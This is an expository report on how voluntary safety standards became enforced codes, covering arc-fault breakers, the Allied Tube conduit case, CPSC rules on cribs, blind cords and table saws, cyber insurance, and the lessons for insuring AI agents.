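Listing, the published result of such tests, gradually became hard for manufacturers to avoid. Contractors and inspectors use listings to check that equipment is suitable for an installation under the code. Large retailers commonly ask for a recognised mark before they stock an electrical product. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, generally expects employers to use electrical equipment certified by a laboratory it recognises.

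### Arc-fault interrupters: a modern rule

One rule from the 1990s passed through all of these bodies. An arc is a discharge of electricity across a gap. It can happen in a home when a connection works loose or a nail damages a cable. An arc can reach several thousand degrees and set fire to wood or insulation, but an ordinary circuit breaker may not react, because it responds only to excess current. UL's standard lets an ordinary breaker rated at 15 amperes carry 30 amperes for two minutes before it trips, and some dangerous arcs draw less than 15.

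In 1992 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) asked the electrical industry to develop a device that would prevent these fires, according to ANSI's *Stopping Fires before They Start*. In 1995 UL investigated possible technologies for the CPSC and concluded that detecting arcs was the most promising. No breaker that did this was on sale at the time. The manufacturers' association formed a task force, which began with a rough draft by John Young of Siemens and finished a proposed standard in December 1996. UL published its own version, UL 1699, in February 1999. *New Technology for Preventing Residential Electrical Fires*, by Lee, Trotta and King, describes how the device works and what the standard requires.

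An arc-fault interrupter monitors the current and cuts it off when the pattern looks like a dangerous arc. It must trip if arcing appears in 8 half-cycles of the current within half a second, a period that contains 60 half-cycles in an American home. The difficulty is that light switches and many motors also produce arcs in normal use. UL 1699 therefore includes three groups of tests:

- **Detecting arcs.** Testers cut through a live cable with a blade, or burn a conducting path into its insulation, and check that the device trips.
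- **Ignoring harmless loads.** They run lamp dimmers, power tools and other equipment and check that it does not trip.
- **Finding hidden arcs.** They combine an arc with other loads that might mask it.

The second group of tests matters because a breaker that cut the power at every spark would pass the first, but people would soon replace it. CPSC staff ran both kinds of test on early devices, and all the devices passed. Lee and colleagues note that the device does not detect a loose connection that glows with heat unless it also causes an arc or a leak of current to ground.

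The 1999 edition of the National Electrical Code required the device on bedroom circuits in new homes, but only from January 2002. The panel that wrote the rule expected the delay to encourage manufacturers to improve the device and UL to finish its standard, according to Electrical Contractor's *AFCIs Offer New Solutions* (2000). Later editions extended the requirement to living rooms, kitchens and other rooms, and to altered wiring in existing homes.

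Opponents in some states have tried to remove the requirement, mainly because the devices are expensive and sometimes trip unnecessarily. IBHS's *Electrical Fires and Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupter Protection* (2017), from an insurers' research institute, lists treadmills and fluorescent lights among the known causes of false trips, though it adds that newer devices have fewer. An arc-fault breaker cost about $40 and an ordinary one about $4, which added $400 to $470 to the cost of a typical new house. IBHS considers this a small price, but insurers pay for fires and not for breakers, and the manufacturers who drafted the standard sell the more expensive breakers. These interests are a reason to look closely at the evidence on fires, though they don't make the rule wrong.

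### What the fire figures can show

Home fires involving an electrical failure or malfunction fell from about 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The device probably caused only a small part of that fall. Estimates cited by IBHS show that the annual average was already just under 50,000 in 2007–2011, when the code had required the device for only a few years, mostly in the bedrooms of new homes. NFPA's *Electrical Fires Fact Sheet* gives an average of 45,210 for 2010–2014, about the same as in 2019, so the number did not fall further as the rule came to cover more rooms and more houses.

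Other changes also reduced fires. Electrical News' *U.S. Sees Significant Drop in Home Electrical Fires and Related Deaths/Injuries* credits smoke alarms and smart-home technology along with the device. According to NFPA's *Home Structure Fires*, reported home fires of all kinds fell by 51 per cent between 1980 and 2018, mostly before 2000.

The totals could also hide a real benefit. The country had more homes in 2019 than in 1996, so fires per home fell further than total fires. A better test would compare homes of similar age and wiring with and without the device. Laboratory tests show that the device detects arcs, but they cannot measure how many fires it has prevented.

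PropertyCasualty360's *The 10 Deadliest Building Fires in US History* (2026) reports an average of more than 31,000 home fires a year involving wiring or lighting equipment for 2019–2023. Comparing that with the 1996 figure of 63,000 would greatly exaggerate the improvement, because the earlier figure includes failures in heaters and other appliances.

### Packing the vote on plastic conduit

Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. In 1978 the company Carlon asked the NFPA to add its plastic conduit to the National Electrical Code, which already permitted steel conduit. Without approval, Carlon could not sell the product in most places where the code was law. Certification laboratories also used the code when they labelled products, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade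 Commission Amicus Curiae*.

The code panel responsible for conduit approved the proposal in December 1979, but it still needed a majority at the NFPA's annual meeting, where anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to recruit new members who would vote against it. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including employees, sales agents and a sales director's wife. Together the steel companies had 230 votes, and the proposal lost 394 to 390.

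Carlon lost its appeals within the NFPA and sued. A jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's consensus process and awarded $3.8 million in damages. The trial judge set the verdict aside under a doctrine that protects companies from antitrust liability when they jointly lobby the government. He reasoned that the NFPA was like a legislature because so many governments adopted its code.

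Seven U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that defence in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, and two dissented. The majority reasoned that the NFPA was a private association with some members who had a financial interest in restraining competition, and that frequent adoption of its code did not make it a legislature. Allied had followed the association's rules, but the majority did not think that was enough. A standard-setting body needs safeguards that prevent members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

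The case is strong evidence that an industry can capture a consensus process without breaking its rules, but weaker evidence that the code was wrong about plastic conduit. Allied's lawyer pointed to scientific evidence that the conduit could be dangerous in a fire, and noted that the jury had found Carlon's appeal full and effective. In 1984 the NFPA allowed the conduit in the code, but only for buildings of up to three storeys. The doubts about safety may well have been genuine, but the steel companies had recruited their 230 voters to defeat a competitor's product, regardless of the evidence about fire risk.

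## Consumer products: voluntary standards that became law and some that stalled

States and cities adopted the boiler and electrical codes one at a time, but consumer products have had a single national regulator since 1972, when the Consumer Product Safety Act created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The Commission can ban products and write binding safety standards. But in most cases the law directs it to defer to standards that private industry largely drafts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*.

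That deference dates from 1981. The Code of Federal Regulations explains that the Commission must rely on a voluntary standard, rather than issue its own, if compliance would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and the industry is likely to comply substantially. Manufacturers can therefore avoid regulation by writing a good standard and following it, but they also have a reason to argue that a weak standard is adequate. Before issuing its own rule, the Commission must find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce the risk.

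### Estimating injuries from a sample of hospitals

The Commission cannot judge whether a standard is adequate without knowing how many people a product injures. Its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects records from a sample of about 100 American hospital emergency departments. Staff give each case a weight and add up the weights to estimate a national total.

The Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that there were 30,000 blade injuries nationally in 2021 (95 per cent confidence interval 24,100 to 35,900). The estimate is based on 655 sampled injuries, each representing about 46. Americans had about 10 million table saws in use that year, so the rate was roughly 30 injuries per 10,000 saws. The historians of the boiler code had no comparable rate for the years after 1915.

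The rate is calculated per saw, so it does not account for how long each saw is used. Ordinary NEISS records also do not show whether a blade guard was in place, so staff ran a special study in 2017 to find out. A sample of hospitals is of little use for tracking rare deaths, especially when the victim never reaches an emergency department.

### Cribs and toys

In May 1998 a portable crib collapsed at a carer's home in Chicago and strangled Danny Keysar, who was 17 months old. The manufacturer had recalled the model five years earlier, but neither his parents nor his carer had heard about the recall.

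Full-size cribs had a different fault. Many had a drop side, which slid down so that a parent could reach the baby. If the hardware broke or was assembled wrongly, the side could partly detach and leave a gap in which a baby could suffocate. The Commission linked at least 32 deaths since 2000 to drop sides, and manufacturers recalled more than 11 million cribs of various kinds between 2007 and 2010. ASTM International, a private standards body, had for years permitted drop sides in its crib standard. It stopped permitting traditional drop sides in December 2009.

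By then Congress had changed the law. A run of recalls in 2007, particularly of toys, had alarmed the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* (2008). One section of that act, the U.S. Code's *Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act*, orders the Commission to issue binding standards for durable infant products such as cribs. These must be substantially the same as the voluntary standards, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk. A good voluntary standard for cribs, which would have been a reason not to regulate under the 1981 rule, therefore became the basis for a binding one.

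The Commission approved its crib rule, based on the ASTM standards, in December 2010, and the rule took effect in June 2011. Shops could no longer sell drop-side cribs, and child-care centres and hotels had until the end of 2012 to replace theirs. The rule was quick for this field, but its effect on deaths is hard to isolate because recalls had already removed many dangerous cribs and families kept using others they owned.

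Toys took an even shorter route. The 2008 act itself made ASTM F963, the existing voluntary toy standard, binding from February 2009.

### Private text as public law

The crib rule is an example of incorporation by reference. An agency can add its own changes to the standard it names, and the Director of the Federal Register has to approve the reference.

For toys and infant products, a revised edition of the standard becomes binding after 180 days unless the Commission rejects it. Congress set this rule to keep the law from falling behind the standard, but it also lets a private committee change a legal duty if the Commission does nothing.

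Limits on public access to these standards have led to lawsuits. Lisa Milice, an expectant mother, sued the Commission because she could not read for free the ASTM standard it had made binding for infant bath seats. A federal appeals court dismissed her case in 2021 because she had filed too late, so it did not decide whether the law must be free to read.

Publishers reply that sales of standards pay for drafting them. ASTM and the NFPA, which publishes the National Electrical Code, sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit group that had posted their standards online. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the group, holding that copyright law's fair-use doctrine allows the non-commercial posting of standards that governments have incorporated into law. The ruling does not require agencies or publishers to post these standards.

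### Window cords

Children can strangle on a window blind's cord by wrapping it around their neck or putting their head through a loop, and they can die silently within minutes. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) lists 209 incidents among children aged eight and under between 2009 and 2021, 100 of them fatal. CPSC staff found the incidents in death certificates, newspaper clippings, consumer complaints and hospital records, and they regard the total as a minimum.

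The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) published its first standard in 1996. Its executive director, Vasami (2022), in *Comments on CPSC-2013-0028*, lists what each edition changed:

- The 1996 edition ended looped pull cords on horizontal blinds and some shades.
- In 2007 the association required a tension device, which fixes to the wall and holds a continuous loop of cord taut.
- The 2018 edition required stock blinds, the ready-made kind, to have no cords, short cords or cords that a child cannot reach.

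Sales of stock blinds rose after the 2018 change, even though some prices doubled. But customers who ordered custom blinds could still ask for long cords. The Consumer Federation of America (2022) says the manufacturers promised in 2017 to start work on custom cords by the middle of 2019. By Vasami's own account, they reopened the standard in May 2021, almost two years late.

Manufacturers had practical reasons for treating custom blinds differently. Vasami counted more than 20 product types, each needing its own engineering, and said that cordless designs did not yet work for some very large, heavy or hard-to-reach blinds. Some disabled people cannot operate a cordless blind by hand and may not be able to afford a motor. He also argued that incidents were falling and that it was too early to tell from the data what the 2018 edition had achieved.

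Consumer groups and the Commission's staff replied that tension devices and warnings depend on what people do at home. A buyer may never screw the device to the wall. Most of the blinds in the incidents staff examined still had their permanent warning label.

In November 2022 the Commission voted unanimously to apply the stock requirements to custom blinds, and gave manufacturers 180 days to comply. The association sued, and in September 2023 a federal appeals court struck the rule down. Judge Pan (2023), in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, identified three errors:

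- **Hidden evidence.** The Commission had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of benefits. Staff could not tell whether the blind was stock or custom in 123 of the 209 incidents, so manufacturers had a real reason to want to check them.
- **Wrong prices.** It estimated the cost of the rule from a survey made up almost entirely of stock blinds, although custom ones cost more on average.
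- **An arbitrary deadline.** It relied on one company's view that 180 days was enough, against 401 industry comments and its own staff, who had recommended one or two years.

The court accepted the Commission's central finding that the voluntary standard did not adequately deal with the danger. The Commission lost because of how it made the rule, and most of its errors were avoidable. Its staff had advised that a later deadline would reduce safety very little, since old blinds stay in homes for years anyway.

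The ruling left custom blinds under the association's 2022 standard, which took effect in June 2024. That standard banned free-hanging cords but still allowed loops with tension devices. Commission staff had voted against it partly because it allowed those loops.

### Table saws

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table. In the 2017 special study, staff estimated that these blades sent 26,500 people to emergency departments that year, 2,800 of them with amputations.

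A saw that limits such injuries has been on sale since 2004. SawStop's system detects contact with skin and jams a brake into the blade, stopping it within milliseconds. In 2003, its inventor, Stephen Gass, and others connected with the company asked the Commission to require such protection on all table saws, a rule from which they stood to profit.

Other manufacturers preferred better blade guards, which the voluntary UL standard required from 2010. In 2015 and 2016, UL asked its standards committee to add a test for active systems such as SawStop's, but both votes failed. The Commission proposed its own test in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2023. Testers would move a probe that imitates a finger into the blade at one metre per second, and the cut could be no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. UL's research had set the boundary between a simple and a complex cut at 4 millimetres, and the Commission's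 staff subtracted half a millimetre for the outer skin. In the staff's tests, SawStop's saw cut the probe by at most 2.8 millimetres and a rival from Bosch by at most 2.5.

#### Are blade guards enough?

Under the 1981 rule, much depended on whether the guards adequately reduced injuries. More and more saws had the new guards between 2010 and 2021, but the Commission found no significant trend in injuries over that period, either in total or per saw. Users often take a guard off to see better or to make certain cuts, and the 2017 study found that most injuries happened on saws without a guard.

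*Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade body, argues that it is too early to judge the effect of the newer guards. Cabinet saws, the largest kind, last 24 years on average, so many saws still have old guards. That is a fair point if cabinet saws cause most injuries, as the institute believes. But the Commission attributes about 61 per cent of injuries to small bench saws, which last 7.5 years on average. If that is right, the newer guards should have begun to show an effect by 2021. The dispute therefore depends partly on the type of saw involved in each injury, which ordinary NEISS records do not include.

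The institute also calculates that SawStop users touch the blade nearly five times as often as other users, and suggests that the technology makes them careless. The comparison is weak evidence because a SawStop owner has to replace the brake after each contact and may well report it, while someone who nicks a finger on an ordinary saw may tell nobody.

#### Patents and price

SawStop's patents were a more serious obstacle. In January 2017, the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing its saw because the saw infringed two of them. In February 2024, SawStop offered to open one important patent to the public if the rule took effect (OHS Online, *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule*, 2024). Three months later, it sued Felder, another maker of safety saws. Commissioners Feldman and Dziak pointed out in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention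 to Act as a "Gatekeeper"* (2024) that the company owned more than 100 patents and had offered only one.

The proposed rule set a performance level without naming a technology. But if every practical way of meeting it infringed a SawStop patent, competitors would need SawStop's permission to sell saws.

The Power Tool Institute cites the Commission's estimate that the price of a bench saw could rise by $285 to $700. Some of these saws cost less than $150, and the institute expects people who can't afford the new ones to turn to more dangerous methods. The Commission estimated that the benefits would still exceed the costs by at least $1.28 billion a year, mostly because finger injuries are expensive.

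In August 2025 the Commission, under Acting Chairman Peter Feldman, announced that it was dropping the proposal. It said it would not pursue rules that reduced consumer choice or gave foreign competitors an unfair advantage; a German company owns SawStop. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'* reports that the National Consumers League, which puts blade injuries at nearly 55,000 a year, including 4,000 amputations, had opposed dropping it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, and any future rule would need a new proposal, according to the Federal Register notice (2025). Buyers can still choose a SawStop, but no federal rule requires other manufacturers to offer the same protection.

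### Why cribs moved faster

The legal route explains the difference better than sympathy for the victims does, because window cords kill small children too. Congress had ordered the Commission to regulate cribs and did not require it to prove that the voluntary standard was inadequate. For custom blinds and table saws, the Commission had to prove that and also defend its estimates of costs and benefits. Rules made by the infant-product route can also survive in court. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026), which had struck down the custom blinds rule, rejected a challenge to the Commission's rule on infant support cushions.

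Industry agreement also mattered, and window blinds offer an unusually close comparison. CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2022), published the same day as the rule on custom blinds, made long, accessible cords on stock blinds a legally recognised hazard. Cords posed the same danger on both kinds of blind, but manufacturers had already accepted the stock requirements in their 2018 standard, and the court's ruling did not affect the stock rule. ASTM had likewise given up drop sides on cribs before the Commission banned them. Saw makers never accepted active protection, and a competitor held the patents on it, an obstacle that crib makers did not face in switching to fixed sides.

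This makes the law look less powerful than the 1972 act suggests. The Commission was most successful when it made a practice mandatory after the industry's own committee had accepted it, which mainly affects the firms that lag behind. It struggled to impose a precaution that most manufacturers had rejected, even with good evidence that the existing standard was inadequate.

### The Commission in 2025 and 2026

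The 1972 act allows the president to remove commissioners only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Commission without citing either cause. A week later the two remaining commissioners voted to withdraw a proposed rule on lithium-ion batteries. A judge reinstated the three in June, and the restored Commission declared the withdrawal void, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. The Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect again in July.

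In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the firings of members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026) reported. The judge who had reinstated the commissioners closed the case on 30 November, citing that decision and a June Supreme Court ruling that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A new president can now change the CPSC's membership at once, and so change what happens to any rule still in draft.

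The Commission regained a quorum on 8 September 2026, when the second of two new members took office, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). In October CPSC publicised a report in which its Inspector General credited the leadership with progress on old management problems. But former staff told Consumer Reports, in *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*, that they fear more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever.

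## Cyber insurance: how far insurers set security standards

Cyber insurance pays for losses from attacks on computer systems, such as the cost of restoring data and of lawsuits after a theft. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to grow the market. Officials hoped cyber insurers would improve security much as fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, give discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their demands each year when policies came up for renewal.

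The cyber insurance market grew. But Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that insurers did little to make their customers' systems safer. Other writers credit insurers with doing much more.

### From stolen data to ransomware

The first cyber insurance policies appeared in the late 1990s and offered narrow cover with low limits, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Demand grew after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report breaches of Californians' personal information. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it. In a 2015 survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, breached firms spent an average of $1.07 million on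 legal costs and $170,000 on notifying the people affected.

State reporting laws also gave insurers some data for setting prices. Insurers had little data on other kinds of attack, which companies did not have to report and usually kept quiet. Meanwhile, insurers excluded digital losses from ordinary liability policies, and separate cyber policies developed to cover them.

That policy came to cover ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far beyond what insurers had expected. Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many policyholders, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They also came to agree on certain minimum controls. These included multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such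 as a code from a phone, and endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack.

Trout and colleagues think that insurers might have reduced the ransomware losses by spreading the use of multi-factor authentication earlier. Competition made that difficult, because an insurer that requires a control can lose customers to one that doesn't. After heavy losses, fewer insurers want the risk and those that remain can set stricter terms, but by then it is too late to prevent the losses that those terms might have averted.

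### What a questionnaire can and cannot find

Hartford Steam Boiler sent an inspector to look at the boiler, whereas a cyber insurer usually sends a form with dozens of questions, such as whether the applicant encrypts its data, updates its software regularly or has a plan for responding to an attack. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts that an attacker could use.

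Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, analysed insurers' application forms and found that they covered some areas reasonably well but included too few questions about best practice overall. The gaps were worst in governance and in incident response and recovery.

Cost helps explain why insurers accept this. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses data on more than 12,000 cyber events. In that data, information firms had about a 1.5 per cent chance of a data breach, and the median loss was $170,000. Multiplying the two gives about $2,550 per firm. The true average is higher because a few breaches cost far more than the median, but an expert audit of every small applicant could still easily cost more than the insurer expects to pay out. The paper models a cheaper approach where the insurer gives a discount on the applicant's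 word and audits some policyholders after they claim. These audits discourage lying, but they happen too late to fix the weakness before the attack.

### The case that insurers achieved little

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that because insurers could not measure security well, most of them based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent heavily on security paid about the same as a careless competitor of the same size, so the discounts officials had hoped for in 2012 mostly did not appear. Insurers could have paid for better assessments, but brokers and clients wanted an undemanding process and could switch to another insurer.

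Insurers also lacked data on what to assess, so better assessment alone would not have been enough. Each insurer saw its own claims, but major insurers did not form a company to pool them until 2021, as Trout and colleagues note. Unlike the causes of boiler accidents, attackers' methods also change when their targets improve their defences, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's.

Insurers were also unsure which controls worked best. They could have learned this from their claims files, but the files often don't record which controls a company had in place when it was attacked. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the lawyers whom insurers supply to oversee investigations. A written finding that the company had neglected a basic precaution could help someone suing it, so the lawyers sometimes prefer that investigators not write one. This may save the insurer money on that claim, but neither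 the insurer nor its customers learn how to prevent the next attack. Hartford Steam Boiler, by contrast, published its findings on the Grover explosion in its own magazine.

### The case that they achieved more

CSIS takes nearly the opposite view in its account of insurance as a regulator. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s but passed laws only for particular sectors. CSIS argues that underwriters' requirements therefore determined corporate security in practice, and that their questionnaires became the standard checklist in the 2010s. It mostly infers this from the lack of other rules and gives no figures on how many companies changed their security to get insurance. Later in the report, it accepts much of Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism and says that insurers "priced risk without disciplining it". Both claims could be true if the questionnaires influenced which controls companies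 bought but nobody checked whether the controls worked.

Cristian Trout replies directly to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), arguing that insurers have begun to solve the information problem. Instead of relying only on a yearly form, insurers now scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud providers that already hold much of the information. In Trout's view, insurers' agreement on multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection shows that they can find precautions that last. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, but says that the research predates the job and that the company did not fund it.

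Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also points to insurers' profits. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, and they typically aim for 40 to 60 per cent. Trout reports a ratio of 32.4 per cent for 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year caused about $3 billion in insured losses. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, which moved office work into homes before security staff were ready, and notes that ratios have since come back down.

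If ransomware claims were already climbing in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic cannot explain the whole surge. The later fall in loss ratios does not show what caused the losses, because higher premiums would have lowered the ratios whatever the cause. A good loss ratio shows that insurers charged enough, which they can do while their customers remain as exposed as before. Trout concedes that the figures reveal little about whether insurers price individual companies accurately, and that exclusions and low limits helped keep cyber insurance profitable. Trout's fallback is that even crude premiums rise as a company grows, which discourages excessive risk-taking, but such premiums give a company no reason to take more care at its present size.

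Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about the lawyers and thinks only public policy can fix the problem, through disclosure rules and clearer liability.

### Do the controls reduce losses?

Companies often buy security after an attack, so a simple comparison can make precautions look harmful. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to avoid this problem using an official survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021. They took the 993 firms that knew of a 2017 government security directive and used full compliance with it as a sign that a firm had taken precautions before the period studied. They estimate that adopting six basic precautions, including two-factor authentication, encryption and prompt updates, cut the yearly probability of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent for the riskiest firms, which were large and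 used e-commerce and cloud services.

The size of that effect is uncertain. Firms that complied fully had on average 15.8 of the survey's 20 precautions, against 14.7 for other firms, and 42 per cent of them had an incident, against 49 per cent of the others. The method adjusts for features such as size and industry, then treats the remaining difference in risk as the effect of the extra precautions, which overstates that effect if compliant firms were also more careful in ways the survey missed. The survey also counted attempted attacks that staff had to deal with as incidents, and only about a tenth of the firms with incidents reported any harm.

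The insurance broker Marsh McLennan had data closer to actual losses. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims, which ran from November 2020 to November 2021 according to Taylor Fry's *Effective cyber hygiene*. Marsh McLennan (2023) reported that firms that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. But firms that automate this work probably have better security teams in general. The broker's 2025 study, described in Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*, stresses that controls must be fully deployed and properly configured, which a yes-or-no answer cannot establish.

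There is good evidence for multi-factor authentication. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts with suspicious activity and found that it gave far better protection than a password alone. A dedicated app did better than codes sent by text message. All six authors worked for Microsoft, which makes such an app. Insurers may still have put too little weight on other controls. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of academic studies and industry papers, gave its two highest rankings to limiting what outsiders can reach from the internet and installing security updates quickly. Scans from outside can check for some weaknesses in both areas, which is a point in favour of the newer methods that Trout describes.

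*MythBusters*, a study by the broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen, tested whether buying cyber insurance affects a company's risk of a ransomware attack. It used more than a decade of data on Marsh clients with revenue under $1 billion, and compared companies that bought insurance with companies of similar earlier risk that did not. It found no evidence that buying insurance increased the risk, which some people had feared because insured companies can afford to pay a ransom. The study's subtitle makes the stronger claim that insurance "doesn't change your risk of an attack". If that is right, buying insurance did not reduce the risk either, which would count against the view that insurers make their customers safer. However, the data include years before insurers agreed on minimum controls, and the study did not measure how severe the attacks were.

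None of this research followed companies before and after an insurer made them adopt a control. There is fair evidence that some controls work, but much less evidence that insurers' demands reduced losses.

### Card payments: a standard imposed by contract

Shops that accept payment cards have faced stricter demands. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other card networks agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. For example, merchants must encrypt card numbers sent over public networks and restrict which staff can see them.

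A council that the card networks founded in 2006 maintains the standard but does not penalize anyone. Penalties are imposed through contracts. A card network can fine the bank that handles a merchant's card payments, and the bank can recover the money from the merchant or stop processing its payments. After intruders broke into the systems of the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa collected more than $13 million from Genesco's banks. The banks passed the cost on to Genesco, which sued Visa.

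Many companies manage with little or no cyber insurance, and Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it covers only 1 to 10 per cent of all cyber losses. Few shops, by contrast, can do without card payments. Card networks can also apply one standard to every merchant, so a merchant cannot escape it by switching banks. Nevada law requires businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of that standard.

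The evidence that PCI DSS works is weak. The largest merchants need a yearly outside assessment, but most small ones fill in a questionnaire about themselves, which has the same drawbacks as an insurer's form. Even an outside assessment can miss a great deal. Assessors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, weeks before thieves began stealing about 40 million card numbers from it. Visa's 2009 claim that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach proves little, because investigators who search a company after a theft will usually find some requirement it had broken. A fair test would compare theft rates at similar merchants with and without the standard, but nearly all merchants came under it at about the same time. A comparison over time is also difficult because chip cards later reduced some kinds of fraud.

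### What carries over to AI agents

The problem of adaptive attackers applies only partly to agents. When an agent deletes the wrong storage volume by mistake, there is no adversary looking for ways around new precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidents should in theory be easier to predict than attacks, but they expect AI to develop so quickly that old data becomes useless. Attackers can also target agents, and insurers would then face the same problem.

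Trout and colleagues expect companies to share data on agents more readily than data on cyberattacks, because figures on how often an agent makes errors neither help attackers nor expose personal details. But a deployer whose agent has harmed customers may still be reluctant to share data because of possible lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

Assessment by questionnaire would be at least as weak for agents. A deployer can truthfully say that a person approves deletions even if that person never reads the requests. But Trout points out that testers can, at fairly low cost, try to make a live AI system fail, which was never possible with a nuclear plant. An insurer could therefore check an approval step directly, unless competition pushed it back to questionnaires. Insurers might also find it harder to build expertise in AI than in cyber risk. One kind of policy now covers most cyber risk,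 while losses from AI can fall under several, and insurers are only starting to exclude them or sell separate cover.

The problem with lawyers is almost the same for AI agents. The logs that explain why an agent deleted a database could also show a court that the deployer had given it far too much access. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured report on the cause before settling a major claim. But that report might cost insurers money in court if they also cover the deployer against lawsuits, so they may not insist on it unless the law requires reporting or protects the reports.

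## Which conditions turned practice into enforced codes

Inspectors across the United States enforce codes for boilers and wiring. Among consumer products, cribs have a binding federal standard, while custom blinds and table saws still rely on voluntary ones. In cybersecurity, shops that accept payment cards must follow the card networks' standard, but many other companies face little more than an insurer's questionnaire.

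Seven conditions might explain these differences. The entries below are judgments based on the four histories, and a reader could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Condition | Boilers | Electricity | Consumer products | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are visible and counted against exposure | Partly: rates for steamboats up to 1860, mostly bare counts later | Partly: 23 of 65 insured mills had fires | Partly: a rate for table saws, counts for cribs and cords | Mostly no: companies kept most attacks quiet |
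| Causes can be traced | Yes, but it took decades | Mostly: too much current overheats a wire | Yes | Partly: lawyers discourage written findings |
| An outsider can check the remedy | Yes, except for hidden cracks | Yes: on site and in the laboratory | Yes for the product, no for how people use it | Weakly: mostly by questionnaire |
| The hazard changes slowly | Yes | Partly: equipment changed fast, the physics did not | Yes | No: attackers adapt |
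| Someone who bears losses can withhold cover or custom | Yes, for factories that wanted insurance | Yes: fire insurers | Hardly: the regulator did this work | Card networks yes, insurers weakly |
| Competitors have a forum in which to agree on one text | Yes, from 1911 | Yes, from 1896 | Yes, but saw makers rejected the key remedy there | Card networks yes, insurers only late |
| Authorities will adopt and enforce it | Yes | Yes | Cribs yes, custom blinds and saws no | Only for some sectors and states |

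### What started the codes

Most of the codes began after accidents that the public could see. The first steamboat act followed the Moselle explosion, the Massachusetts boiler rules followed the Grover explosion, and the crib standard followed a run of recalls. Wiring is a partial exception because no famous disaster prompted its rules. Insurers began writing them after fires in the mills they covered.

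A financial interest in preventing accidents did not always lead people to act before one happened. From 1975, American law made nuclear plant operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but Trout notes that they formed an effective body to police themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

None of the codes needed an accident rate to get started. Congress made crib rules compulsory in response to deaths and recalls. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had a good estimate of injuries per table saw but still withdrew its rule. Counting failures against exposure helps people find out whether a rule works, but it doesn't necessarily persuade them to adopt it.

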